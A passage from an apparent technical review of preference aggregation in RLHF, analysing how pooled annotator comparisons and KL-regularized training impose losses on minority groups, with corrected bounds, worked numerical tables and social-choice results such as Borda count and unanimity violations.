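In an example with the same 80/20 split, features of ±½, uniform reference and β = 1, the groups hardly disagree. The majority values A above B by 0.01, and the minority values B above A by 0.01. The majority chooses A with probability 0.5025 and the minority with probability 0.4975, so the pooled probability is 0.5015 and the pooled reward difference is 0.006. The minority's own policy would give A with probability 0.4975, and the pooled policy gives it with probability 0.5015. The minority's loss is the KL divergence between these two policies, which is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

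For the printed bound, λ_ψ is ½, D is ½, L_π is 2.01, ε is 0.0050 and 1 − η(u) is 0.8. The formula gives

(½ × 0.0050 × 0.8)/(64 × 2.01 × ¼) = 6.2 × 10⁻⁵,

nearly twice the true loss. The features are already centred here and β is 1, so neither the normalizing constants nor the curvature is to blame.

Halving both groups' reward differences cuts the true loss to about a quarter but only halves the printed bound. When the groups nearly agree, the loss is proportional to the square of the disagreement, so any lower bound proportional to the disagreement fails when the disagreement is small enough. In this set-up, the printed bound fails whenever the groups' reward differences are smaller than about 0.019 in each direction. With a lighter penalty, it fails for larger disagreements too, because the printed formula divides by β² rather than β. At β = 0.1 and reward differences of ±0.05, it gives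 0.024, three times the true loss of 0.0079.

### The repaired bound

With each step corrected, the chain is

Gap_u ≥ (β/2)·‖π − π_u‖² ≥ (βc²/2)·‖log π − log π_u‖² ≥ (λ̃c²/(2β))·‖φ* − φ_u‖².

Squaring Lemma 1 and substituting it gives

**Gap_u ≥ λ̃·c²·ε²·(1 − η(u))²/(32β·D²).**

This inequality holds whenever the pooled fit is exact, but it is extremely weak. The number c can't exceed one over the number of possible responses, and λ̃ can't exceed that number times D². The bound is therefore at most c/(32β). A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁵⁰ different responses of 100 tokens, so the repaired bound is practically zero for a language model.

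A different route loses much less. Let d be the pooled reward minus the group's reward, and move gradually from one to the other through the rewards r_u + s·d, with s going from 0 to 1. Let π_s be the optimal policy at each stage. The second derivative of log Z along this path is the variance of d under π_s, divided by β². Integrating by parts turns the identity for the gap into

Gap_u = (1/β)·∫₀¹ s·Var_{π_s}(d) ds,

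which is exact. Now take two responses to the same prompt, y and y′, that both have a probability of at least c under π and under π_u. Every π_s is a normalized geometric mixture of those two policies, so it also gives each response a probability of at least c. The variance of d is then at least (c/2)·(d(y) − d(y′))². And because the logistic curve has a slope of at most ¼, the difference d(y) − d(y′) is at least four times as large as the gap between the pooled and the group's choice probabilities. Putting these together for a single prompt,

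**Gap_u ≥ (4c/β)·(p(y ≻ y′) − p_u(y ≻ y′))².**

The features, D and λ̃ no longer appear, and c now concerns only two responses. When ε refers to the same pair, the difference in brackets is at least (1 − η(u))·ε in size, so this also gives a bound in the theorem's terms, 4cε²(1 − η(u))²/β. With several prompts, one can apply the bound to each and average.

The table compares the bounds for the minority in the 80/20 example.

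| Reward differences | β | True loss | Printed bound | Repaired bound | Bound without features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| ±0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0079 | 0.024 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0060 |
| ±2 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.0023 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.177 |

The printed bound holds for the original A/B example in the last row, but the loss is more than 400 times as large. The bound without features is almost exact when the disagreement is slight, but the true loss is about six times that bound when the disagreement is strong.

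### Groups for which ε is zero

Even if correctly proved, the theorem would not cover many groups that lose. Suppose the three groups in the earlier example, which each value a different response at 2, each supply a third of the comparisons. Averaged over the three possible pairs, each group is equally far from the other two, so ε is zero for all of them. The pooled reward is the same for every response, and with a uniform reference the policy stays uniform. At β = 1 each group loses 0.474, but the theorem does not show that any of them must lose.

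Two groups with the same preferences also reduce each other's ε to zero. If the minority in the A/B example is split into two halves that each supply 10% of the comparisons, the comparisons themselves don't change, so the pooled policy is the same and each half still loses 0.999. But both halves are equally far from the majority, so ε drops from 0.762 to zero. The printed guarantee therefore depends on how the researcher draws the groups, even though the loss doesn't.

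Moderates have a similar problem, because on a single pair of responses only a group at one end of the range of preferences can have a positive ε. Suppose 10% of the comparisons come from people who choose A with probability 0.1, 30% from people with probability 0.5, and 60% from people with probability 0.9. The pooled probability is 0.70. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the middle group's optimal policy would produce A half the time, but the pooled policy produces it 70% of the time, so the group loses 0.082. Yet its ε is negative whichever other group serves as j.

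All three problems come from the triangle inequality, which compares group u with the other groups one at a time. It is better to merge everyone else into a single group with choice probability p_rest, weighted by their shares. Then on every pair

p − p_u = (1 − η(u))·(p_rest − p_u),

with no inequality at all. The bound without features uses this difference directly. It gives a positive guarantee in all three cases, and it is zero only where the rest of the population, on average, chooses just as the group does.

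### What survives without ε

The central claim of Chakraborty and colleagues does not require ε or a bound on the smallest probability. By the identity, a group's gap is positive whenever the pooled policy differs from the group-optimal policy on prompts that occur. On a single pair of responses, a group loses exactly when its choice probability differs from the pooled one.

Researchers who want a number can stop after the first step of the proof, once β is in place. Let S be any set of responses, such as all those under 50 words. Pinsker's inequality gives

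Gap_u ≥ 2β·(π(S) − π_u(S))²,

where π(S) is how often the shared policy gives a response in S. If the pooled policy writes short answers 20% of the time and the group's own policy would do so 70% of the time, the group loses at least 0.5β. In the A/B example, taking S to be response A gives 0.742, against a true loss of 0.999. This bound doesn't get weaker as the number of possible responses grows, and it holds for any shared policy, however developers trained it. To use it, though, one needs samples from a policy trained for the group, or at least a good estimate of how often that policy would give such responses.

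## How the loss changes with disagreement, group size and regularization

A lower bound guarantees some minimum loss, but it doesn't show how the loss itself responds when a group grows or the penalty gets lighter. The integral formula from the last section does, because it is exact. If d is the pooled reward minus the group's reward, then

Gap_u = (1/β)·∫₀¹ s·Var_{π_s}(d) ds,

where π_s is the optimal policy for the reward r_u + s·d. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) proves the same formula for any reward and an approximation to it. Here the pooled reward is the approximation, and the error comes from other people's preferences.

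### When the groups nearly agree

If d is small compared with β, every π_s is close to π_u, so the variance hardly changes along the path. The integral of s from 0 to 1 is ½, which leaves

**Gap_u ≈ Var_{π_u}(r − r_u)/(2β),**

where r is the pooled reward. To see how good the approximation is, let M be the range of d, its largest value minus its smallest. Each π_s gives any response a probability within a factor of e^(M/β) of the one π_u gives it, so the true loss is within the same factor of the approximation. If M is a tenth of β, the approximation is off by 11% at most.

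*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) expresses the loss as 1/β times the variance of d under a single policy somewhere along the path. The equality in the main text omits a factor between 0 and 1. This factor is close to ½ when d is small, so omitting it would double the result above. The upper bound that the paper derives from the equality is still valid.

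With two groups, the fit averages choice probabilities. Over a short stretch the logistic curve is almost straight, so averaging probabilities amounts to averaging rewards, and r is about η(u)·r_u + (1−η(u))·r_j. Subtracting r_u leaves (1−η(u))·(r_j − r_u), and therefore

**Gap_u ≈ (1−η(u))²·Var_{π_u}(r_j − r_u)/(2β).**

With more groups, r_j becomes the share-weighted average of the other groups' rewards. In the earlier example where the two groups' reward differences were ±0.01, the formula gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the exact loss to two digits.

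The loss stops growing with the square of the disagreement once preferences are strong. In the next table, the minority's share stays at 20% and β stays at 1, while both groups' preferences between A and B get stronger.

| Reward differences | ±0.5 | ±1 | ±2 | ±4 | ±8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's loss | 0.079 | 0.298 | 0.999 | 2.66 | 5.90 |

Increasing the disagreement from ±0.5 to ±1 multiplies the loss by 3.8, but increasing it from ±4 to ±8 multiplies it by only 2.2. Annotators with strong preferences already pick their favourite almost every time, so the pooled probability of A can't exceed 80%, and the pooled reward difference can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39, however strong the majority's preference. With these settings the shared policy gives A about 80% of the time, so the minority loses about 80% of its own reward difference, minus a constant 0.5.

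### The group's share

Under the approximation, the loss also depends on the square of the other group's share. The A/B example with differences of ±2 is a hard test of this because its groups are far from agreement. The table gives two predictions, one proportional to 1 − η(u), as in the printed theorem, and the other to (1 − η(u))². Both are scaled to match the exact loss of a minority whose share approaches zero.

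| Minority's share | Exact loss | Quadratic prediction | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.434 | 0.381 | 0.762 |
| 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.975 | 1.219 |
| 0.1 | 1.242 | 1.234 | 1.371 |
| Near 0 | 1.523 | 1.523 | 1.523 |

The quadratic prediction is clearly better, though it fits this well partly because of the settings. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the shared policy gives A exactly as often as the pooled annotators choose it, so its distance from the minority's own policy is proportional to 1 − η(u). The divergence then grows roughly as the square of that distance.

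Without the rescaling, the small-difference formula would be too low by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 at every share in the table. It uses the variance under the minority's own policy, which is small because that policy nearly always gives B. The variance is much larger under the more evenly split policies along the path.

As Chakraborty and colleagues remark, the loss keeps increasing as a group's share of the comparisons goes to zero, but it levels off. Going from a tenth of the comparisons to none raises the minority's loss by another 0.28. Because the curve is flat at this end, developers can't help a very small group much by collecting a little more data from it. Raising its share from 1% to 5% reduces its loss by only 8%.

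### When the penalty is light

Developers seldom use a β as large as 1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. They show that for two responses the optimal policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·p^(1/β),

where p is the fraction of the annotators who prefer y. So at β = 0.1 training raises the population's preferences to the tenth power. If 80% prefer one response and the reference is even, the policy gives that response 99.9999% of the time.

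In the A/B example, the minority's 20% share lowers the pooled probability of choosing A to 72.85%, but the policy still gives A 99.995% of the time. The minority's own policy would almost always give B, so the minority loses 2.00, the entire difference between its rewards for B and A.

As β goes to zero, the policy always gives the pooled winner, the response with the highest pooled reward. The KL penalty stays finite for any response the reference can produce, so β times the penalty vanishes. The loss becomes

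max over y of r_u(y) − r_u(pooled winner).

With two responses, this is a step function of the group's share. The table shows the step forming.

| Share of the group that prefers B | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | Limit as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 1.79 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.89 | 2 |
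| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, raising the group's share of annotators from 1% to 30% would reduce its loss by only about 0.005. Raising the share from 40% to 60% would remove nearly all of the loss. Adding annotators from a small group therefore barely reduces its loss until the group makes up close to half of the annotators.

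The jump comes where the pooled choice probability crosses one half. That happens at a share of

η* = (p_j − ½)/(p_j − p_u),

where p_u and p_j are the two groups' probabilities of choosing A. In the symmetric example η* is 50%, but a consistent minority can win with much less. If the majority chooses A only 60% of the time and the minority chooses B 95% of the time, the minority needs just over 18% of the comparisons. With 20%, it wins, and the majority loses 0.41 in the limit. With 10%, the minority loses 2.94.

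With more than two responses, the loss depends on whether the groups have the same favourites. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a policy trained on one weighting of several criteria and judged by another. When the KL weight is small enough, the policy is strictly suboptimal under the second weighting unless both weightings have the same top responses. Two groups could therefore disagree about every response except the best one, and their loss would still go to zero as the KL weight does.

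As the penalty gets lighter, a group's loss can rise and then fall. For a group with 60% of the comparisons, the loss rises from 0.04 at β = 10 to 0.39 at β = 0.5, then falls to 0.07 at β = 0.1. A lighter penalty always moves a policy further from the reference. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves this by showing that the derivative of the divergence with respect to 1/β is a variance divided by β. Both the shared policy and the policy the group would choose move this way. At first the group's policy moves towards B faster than the shared policy does, so the loss rises. With a light enough penalty, both policies nearly always give B, so the loss falls.

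A heavy penalty does not usefully protect a minority either. At β = 10, a minority whose share of the group approaches zero loses only 0.20 relative to a policy trained for it alone, but that policy would gain only 0.05 over the reference. The shared policy therefore leaves the minority 0.15 below the reference.

These figures all assume a uniform reference. At a practical β, a lopsided reference can shift the jump a long way. If the reference gives A 99% of the time and β is 0.1, the group that prefers B needs about 65% of the comparisons before the policy gives B more often than A. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that such references are common, because the probability of a long answer is a product of many token probabilities, so two independently written answers are likely to have vastly different probabilities. It calls the extreme result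 "preference collapse" and finds that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family, the f-divergences, doesn't prevent it.

Slocum and colleagues fault the penalty for using one weight to control both how close the policy stays to the reference and how varied its answers are. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety its own weight, α, and leads to a policy proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α)·p^(1/α). With α = 1 and a uniform reference, the policy gives each response as often as the population prefers it.

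In the A/B example at β = 0.1, that would lower the minority's loss from 2.00 to 1.40 and raise the majority's from almost nothing to 0.48, measured by the standard regularized reward. Both groups still share one policy, so the larger loss still can't fall below 0.93 at this β. When Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open language model, their method worked best between the standard setting and full proportionality. They suggest noise as one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used, and if much of that disagreement is random error, exaggerating the majority's choice partly corrects it.

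### A ceiling on the loss

The figures for light penalties level off at 2, and a short argument shows that some ceiling always exists. Because r_u = r − d, every policy satisfies F_{r_u}(π) = F_r(π) − E_π[d]. Apply this to both terms of the alignment gap:

Gap_u = [F_r(π_u) − F_r(π)] + E_π[d] − E_{π_u}[d].

The pooled policy π maximizes F_r, so the bracket is at most zero. Two averages of d can't differ by more than its range, so

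**Gap_u ≤ E_π[d] − E_{π_u}[d] ≤ M.**

With many prompts, M is the average of the per-prompt ranges. In their review of earlier work, Zhao and colleagues give the same decomposition, where d is the error of a reward estimated from limited data.

The loss is at most M, which doesn't depend on the KL weight β, so the loss stays bounded as β shrinks. It also stays bounded as the group's share goes to zero, because the pooled reward then approaches the other group's reward. In the A/B example, M is never more than 4. No smaller multiple of M would bound the loss in general, because when the minority has slightly less than half of the comparisons, M is barely above 2 and the loss approaches 2 as β goes to zero.

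For heavier penalties the integral gives a lower ceiling. A quantity with range M has a variance of at most M²/4 under any distribution, so

Gap_u ≤ M²/(8β).

For a vanishingly small minority, this ceiling is 0.200 at β = 10, where the true loss is 0.199, and 2 at β = 1, where the true loss is 1.52. When β is below M/8, the first ceiling is lower. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves a version of the earlier squared-error bound for learners whose reward model can't represent the true reward exactly.

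The same change from quadratic to linear appears in lower bounds for a different problem. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner who repeatedly picks one of K options and sees a noisy reward. To show that every learner must sometimes do badly, they construct two reward functions that differ by order Δ on a single option. The learner can't yet tell the two apart, so she has to use one policy for both, much as developers do with two groups of annotators. Ji and colleagues' expression for the sum of the two losses has the same form as the two-group floor with equal weights.

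With a light penalty, where Δ/β is at least of order log K, the combined loss is of order Δ and doesn't depend on β. With a heavy penalty, it is of order Δ²/(βK). The factor of 1/K arises because the penalty keeps the policy close to a uniform reference, so the policy gives the disputed option only about one time in K. When the two rewards differ on m options, the loss under a heavy penalty is m times as large. Under a heavy penalty, a group of annotators therefore loses little from a dispute over one rare kind of answer, but much more from a dispute over tone or length, which affects every answer.

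### A small share and a small sample

A group that supplies few comparisons has two separate problems. Its small share of the data pulls the pooled reward away from what the group wants, and having few comparisons makes the group's own reward hard to estimate. The MaxMin-RLHF proof assumes unlimited data, so only the share matters there, as in the tables above.

A group can lose far more from pooling than from random error. Suppose the minority in the A/B example supplies 100 of 500 comparisons, and developers know which ones they are. If they fitted a reward to those 100 alone, with β = 1, the minority would lose about 1/(2 × 100), or 0.005, on average from random error. If they pooled all 500, it would lose about 1.00. With a thousand times as much data in the same proportions, the loss from random error would fall to 0.000005, while the loss from pooling would stay at 1.00. If developers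 instead kept the minority's 100 comparisons and added 500 from the majority, they would know as much about the minority as before, but its loss under the pooled policy would rise to 1.24.

Real reward models must estimate far more than one number from each group, so a small sample can matter much more than it does here. Mukherjee and colleagues criticize MaxMin-RLHF for this weakness.

Changing the mix of groups in a dataset of fixed size changes both a group's share of the data and its number of examples. *Representation Matters* (2021), a study of classifiers, separated the two effects by varying both the ratio between two groups and the total amount of data. It modelled a group's error as a constant plus two terms, one that shrinks as the group's own sample grows and one that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. If the dataset keeps growing at a fixed ratio, both terms approach zero, and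 the remaining error does not depend on the ratio.

That is plausible when the groups have different data but agree on what counts as a correct answer. It can't be right when the pooled preferences conflict, because the constant would have to depend on the group's share of the comparisons. With unlimited data, a group with half of the comparisons still loses 0.43, and a group with a fifth loses 1.00.

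A larger share doesn't help every group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) had trouble fitting the same model to its own experiments because some groups, such as those defined by gender in the medical dataset MIMIC, did no better when they made up more of the training data. The same would happen to a group of annotators whose rewards match everyone else's, because d is zero for that group and it loses nothing from pooling at any share.

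## What a reward fitted to pooled comparisons measures

The MaxMin-RLHF proof assumes that one reward reproduces the pooled choice probabilities exactly, but usually no reward does when there are three or more responses. Maximum likelihood then returns a reward that matches how often each response wins overall but not the choice probabilities for individual pairs. Even an exact fit can favour a response with a lower average reward across annotators. If the reward function is not flexible enough, the fit can also rank a response above one that every annotator prefers.

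### Why one reward cannot reproduce the pooled choices

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of y beating y′ are exp(r(y) − r(y′)). The odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C must therefore equal the odds of A beating C.

We can add a response C to the 80/20 example. The majority values A above B by 2 and B above C by 2, and the minority has exactly the opposite preferences.

| Comparison | Majority | Minority | Pooled | Pooled odds |
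|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.728 | 2.68 |
| B over C | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.728 | 2.68 |
| A over C | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.789 | 3.74 |

Each group passes the test on its own, but the mixture fails it because the first two odds multiply to 7.20 and the third is only 3.74. To pass, A would have to beat C 87.8% of the time, which can't happen because the majority makes only 80% of the comparisons and the minority almost never picks A over C.

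When preferences are weak, the log-odds nearly add up. At steps of ±2, the log-odds of A over C fall 0.65 short of the sum of the other two. At steps of ±0.1, they fall only 0.0002 short, so the earlier approximation for groups that nearly agree still holds.

### What the fit preserves

Maximum likelihood can still select a reward when none fits the comparisons exactly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this reward as the utility of a "mythical" user who best explains everybody's choices. They note that it exists, and is unique up to a constant, if every response wins at least one comparison against every other.

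Let ρ(y, z) be the fraction of comparisons that pit y against z. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero gives, for every response y,

Σ_z ρ(y, z)·σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z ρ(y, z)·p(y ≻ z).

The left side is the fraction of all comparisons that the fitted reward predicts y will win, and the right side is the fraction y actually wins. The fit must match these totals, but it need not match the results for individual pairs.

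If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted reward puts A above B by 0.79 and B above C by the same amount. It predicts that A beats B 68.8% of the time, four points too low, and that A beats C 83.0% of the time, four points too high. These errors cancel, so the reward still matches A's overall win rate of 75.9%. When the fit is inexact, as it is here, the bound without features from the discussion of MaxMin-RLHF holds with the fitted probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)) in place of the pooled probability p(y ≻ y′).

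The fit can also miss a disagreement altogether. Suppose three equally common groups assign the rewards 4, 2 and 0, the first to A, B and C in that order, the second to B, C and A, and the third to C, A and B. In the pooled data A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 59% of the time. Every response wins half of its comparisons, so the fit gives all three the same reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that as preferences become weak, the fitted reward approaches a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds, which discards all such cycles. Each pair is weighted by how often annotators compare it.

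### Borda count

The fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, here a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for data with "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the group she belongs to.

The proof assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward free to take any value for each response. It also allows a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a best fit exists and doesn't change the ranking. The paper models annotators who always pick the response with the higher utility, given the hidden context. But the proof uses only the pooled probabilities, so it also covers groups of Bradley–Terry annotators.

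*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the underlying identity back to Zermelo and gives a short proof for any distribution D, provided that both responses in a pair are independent draws from it. The condition above then becomes

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. As the KL weight β goes to zero, the shared policy always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that DPO behaves the same way in this setting.

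Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, every annotator's utility equals the response's number. From 0.8 up, half of the annotators get twice that number and the other half get nothing, so the average utility still equals the number. The response at 1 has the highest average utility, but it wins 55% of its comparisons and has the same Borda count as the response at 0.45. The learned reward closely followed Borda count rather than average utility.

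Their experiment with a language model is weaker evidence for the theorem. They trained a reward model on comparisons in which half of the labels rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, with no indication of which was which. On 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to get around safety training, it scored the unsafe response higher in 25% of the pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained on harmlessness alone and 52% for one trained on helpfulness alone. Pooling did make the reward model less safe than training on harmlessness alone, but almost any way of averaging the two goals would have produced a rate between 4% and 52%.

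### The ranking depends on which pairs annotators compare

Another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues has three responses, here called X, Y and Z.

| Share of annotators | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each annotator always picks the response she values more. X has the highest average utility, at 6 compared with 2.8 for Y and 2 for Z, and it beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But Y beats Z with 90%, which gives Y the highest Borda count. A majority can therefore lose from pooling too, because with a light enough penalty the shared policy always gives Y, and the group with 60% of the annotators gets 3 instead of 10.

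The result changes if the same annotators compare different pairs.

| Pairs compared, equally often | Fitted reward of X minus Y |
|---|---|
| All three | −0.15 |
| X–Y and X–Z | 0.41 |
| X–Y and Y–Z | 0.41 |
| X–Z and Y–Z | −1.79 |

In the third row, Y wins 65% of its comparisons and X wins 60%, yet the fit ranks X first because half of Y's comparisons are against the weak response Z, and the fit adjusts for Z's weakness. The Borda theorem doesn't apply because the two responses in a pair are not independent draws from one distribution.

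The fitted reward depends on how responses are sampled even when the draws are independent. In this example, Y gets a higher reward than X exactly when Z makes up more than a quarter of the sampled responses, as it does when all three are equally common. If developers add one paraphrase each of X and Y and compare all five responses equally often, Z's share falls to a fifth and X gets the higher reward, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution from which developers sample responses, unless a single Bradley–Terry reward reproduces the choices exactly.

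Language models often produce paraphrases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Developers who use it must decide how to measure closeness.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda count. If just over a sixth of X's supporters pretended to prefer Z to Y, X would overtake Y in the equal-comparison case.

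Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. According to the same survey, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win. X would then come first. In the 80/20 example, though, the minority would lose what little influence it has, because the majority would win every vote.

### Strength of preference

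With only two responses the pooled reward fits exactly, and it can still point the wrong way. Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from people who value A above B by 1, and 20% from people who value B above A by 6. The average reward favours B by 0.4. But the pooled probability of choosing A is

0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−6) = 0.585,

so the pooled reward favours A by 0.34. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the pooled reward leads to a policy that gives A 97% of the time, while the average reward would lead to one that gives A 2% of the time.

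As in the earlier examples with strong preferences, the minority already chooses its favourite almost every time. A stronger preference would therefore barely lower the pooled probability of A, which would not fall below 58% however strongly the minority felt.

With many responses, the fitted reward ranks them by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this is equivalent to replacing each annotator's utility for a response with that response's percentile in her own ranking, then averaging across annotators. An annotator's top response therefore counts the same whether she desperately needs it or only slightly prefers it to the rest. In their example, most users of a chatbot for college applicants come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on all users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the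 grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones a lot.

They also point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, so ignoring strength is sometimes good. And the minority's 6 may only mean that its members choose very consistently. But the pooled reward discounts strong preferences whether or not there is a good reason to, and no other procedure can reliably recover average reward from unlabelled comparisons alone.

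Siththaranjan and colleagues do find a case in which the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Annotators' deviations from each response's average utility must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one, and a mild further condition on small differences must hold. These assumptions describe random error fairly well, but groups with consistent tastes violate independence, because someone who likes one short answer more than average probably likes the next one too.

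### Overruling a unanimous preference

If every annotator prefers response y to response y′, the reward should rank y higher. Social choice theorists call this requirement unanimity or Pareto optimality. An unrestricted reward meets it under the conditions of the Borda theorem, because y does at least as well as y′ against every other response and beats y′ directly, so y has the higher Borda count.

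Without independent draws, even an unrestricted reward can fail. We can extend the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with a response A′ that every group values 0.01 less than A. If annotators compare only A with C, C with B, and B with A′, the first response in each pair wins 41% of the time. Because the three log-odds add up, the fitted reward puts A′ above A by 1.13.

A linear reward, which is a weighted sum of fixed features, can fail even when every annotator compares every pair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* presents a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues that covers any loss function that can fall below its value at zero and is either strictly convex, or convex and nondecreasing. The logistic loss used in RLHF meets these conditions. For any such loss, there are features and annotators for which the best linear reward reverses a unanimous preference.

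In a small example, each answer has one score for accuracy and one for warmth, both relative to a first draft. Two-thirds of the annotators always pick the more accurate answer, and the other third always pick the warmer one.

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Actual win rate | Fitted linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0 | 0 | 22% | 0 |
| Revised draft | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% | −0.02 |
| Blunt answer | 1 | −3 | 56% | 0.44 |
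| Very blunt answer | 8 | −8 | 67% | 0.86 |

Every annotator prefers the revised draft to the draft, but the fitted reward ranks it lower. The fit gives accuracy a weight of −0.058 and warmth a weight of −0.165, although no annotator wants less of either. The very blunt answer is eight times as accurate as the blunt one but wins only slightly more often. A linear reward best matches this by crediting both answers for their coldness and slightly penalizing accuracy. These large differences determine the fit's only two weights, so it can't also match the small improvement in the revised draft. An answer with 5 more points of both accuracy and warmth than the draft would score 1.12 lower, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to avoid improvements that every annotator wants. An unrestricted reward fitted to the same comparisons would rank the revised draft well above the draft.

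Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the problem remains with two more flexible kinds of reward, polynomials and small neural networks. Both theorems require a loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. The logistic loss meets these conditions. In both theorems, the problem already arises with two features and three annotators, each of whom always picks the response that lies further in her own fixed direction.

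The first theorem is that, for any fixed degree, the best polynomial reward of at most that degree can violate unanimity. The proof for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, with two at the same point and the rest arranged so that only one polynomial attains the lowest possible loss. That polynomial falls as either feature rises. The proof then moves one of the two matching responses slightly in a direction that every annotator likes. The best polynomial changes only slightly, so it ranks the improved response below the other.

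The second theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of d ReLU units, for any fixed d of at least 2. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. For each d, the violation occurs under some finite limit on the size of the network's parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size.

These are worst cases, and the number of responses they need grows with the flexibility of the reward. If a reward class can reproduce the best unrestricted rewards for the responses at hand, and annotators compare all pairs, unanimity holds. The theorems don't establish how often real reward models rank a response above one that every annotator prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. They think the result matters more when the voters are a few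 written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. A response could then score worse than another on every principle and still earn a higher reward.

The best linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the differences between the feature vectors of compared responses have the same length and point in all directions equally often. The result also requires that at least two annotators want different things, and that the loss be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. If the lengths vary with direction, a reward fitted with the logistic loss can still violate a unanimous preference, even when all directions are equally common.

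Real comparisons won't cover all directions evenly, but developers can easily rescale the lengths of the feature differences. In the drafts example, scaling every difference to length 1 before fitting is enough to put the revised draft back above the draft.

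## What comparisons without annotator labels cannot reveal

Suppose two populations make the same choices in the same proportions, but different responses would serve them best. Without annotator labels, every training method gives both populations the same policy, which is wrong for at least one of them. Developers can correct a poor fit with a more flexible reward, a better choice of pairs or rescaled features, but these changes don't solve this problem.

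### Two populations with identical comparisons

Suppose each annotator compares responses A and B once. In one population, a fifth of the annotators strongly prefer B and the rest slightly prefer A. In a second population, a fifth strongly prefer A and the rest slightly prefer B.

| | 20% of annotators prefer | 80% of annotators prefer | A wins | Average reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | B by 6 | A by 0.508 | 50% | B by 0.79 |
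| Population 2 | A by 6 | B by 0.508 | 50% | A by 0.79 |

The small group almost always picks its favourite, and the large group picks the other response 62.4% of the time. These preferences cancel exactly, so either population produces a series of fair coin flips. If a method has to identify the response that is better on average and chooses B with probability q, it is right with probability q in population 1 and 1 − q in population 2, so it can't beat guessing in both, however many comparisons it uses.

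### Why no method can learn the average reward

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a general version of this. They assume several types of user, each with its own reward, and try to rank responses by average reward. They use the average because users' choices don't determine the level of each type's reward, and under weak regularity conditions only a weighted sum of the rewards (or a formula that ranks responses the same way) gives the same ranking whatever levels one picks. If one maximizes the smallest reward instead, the ranking can depend on the levels, as in the earlier example of adding 10 to the majority's rewards.

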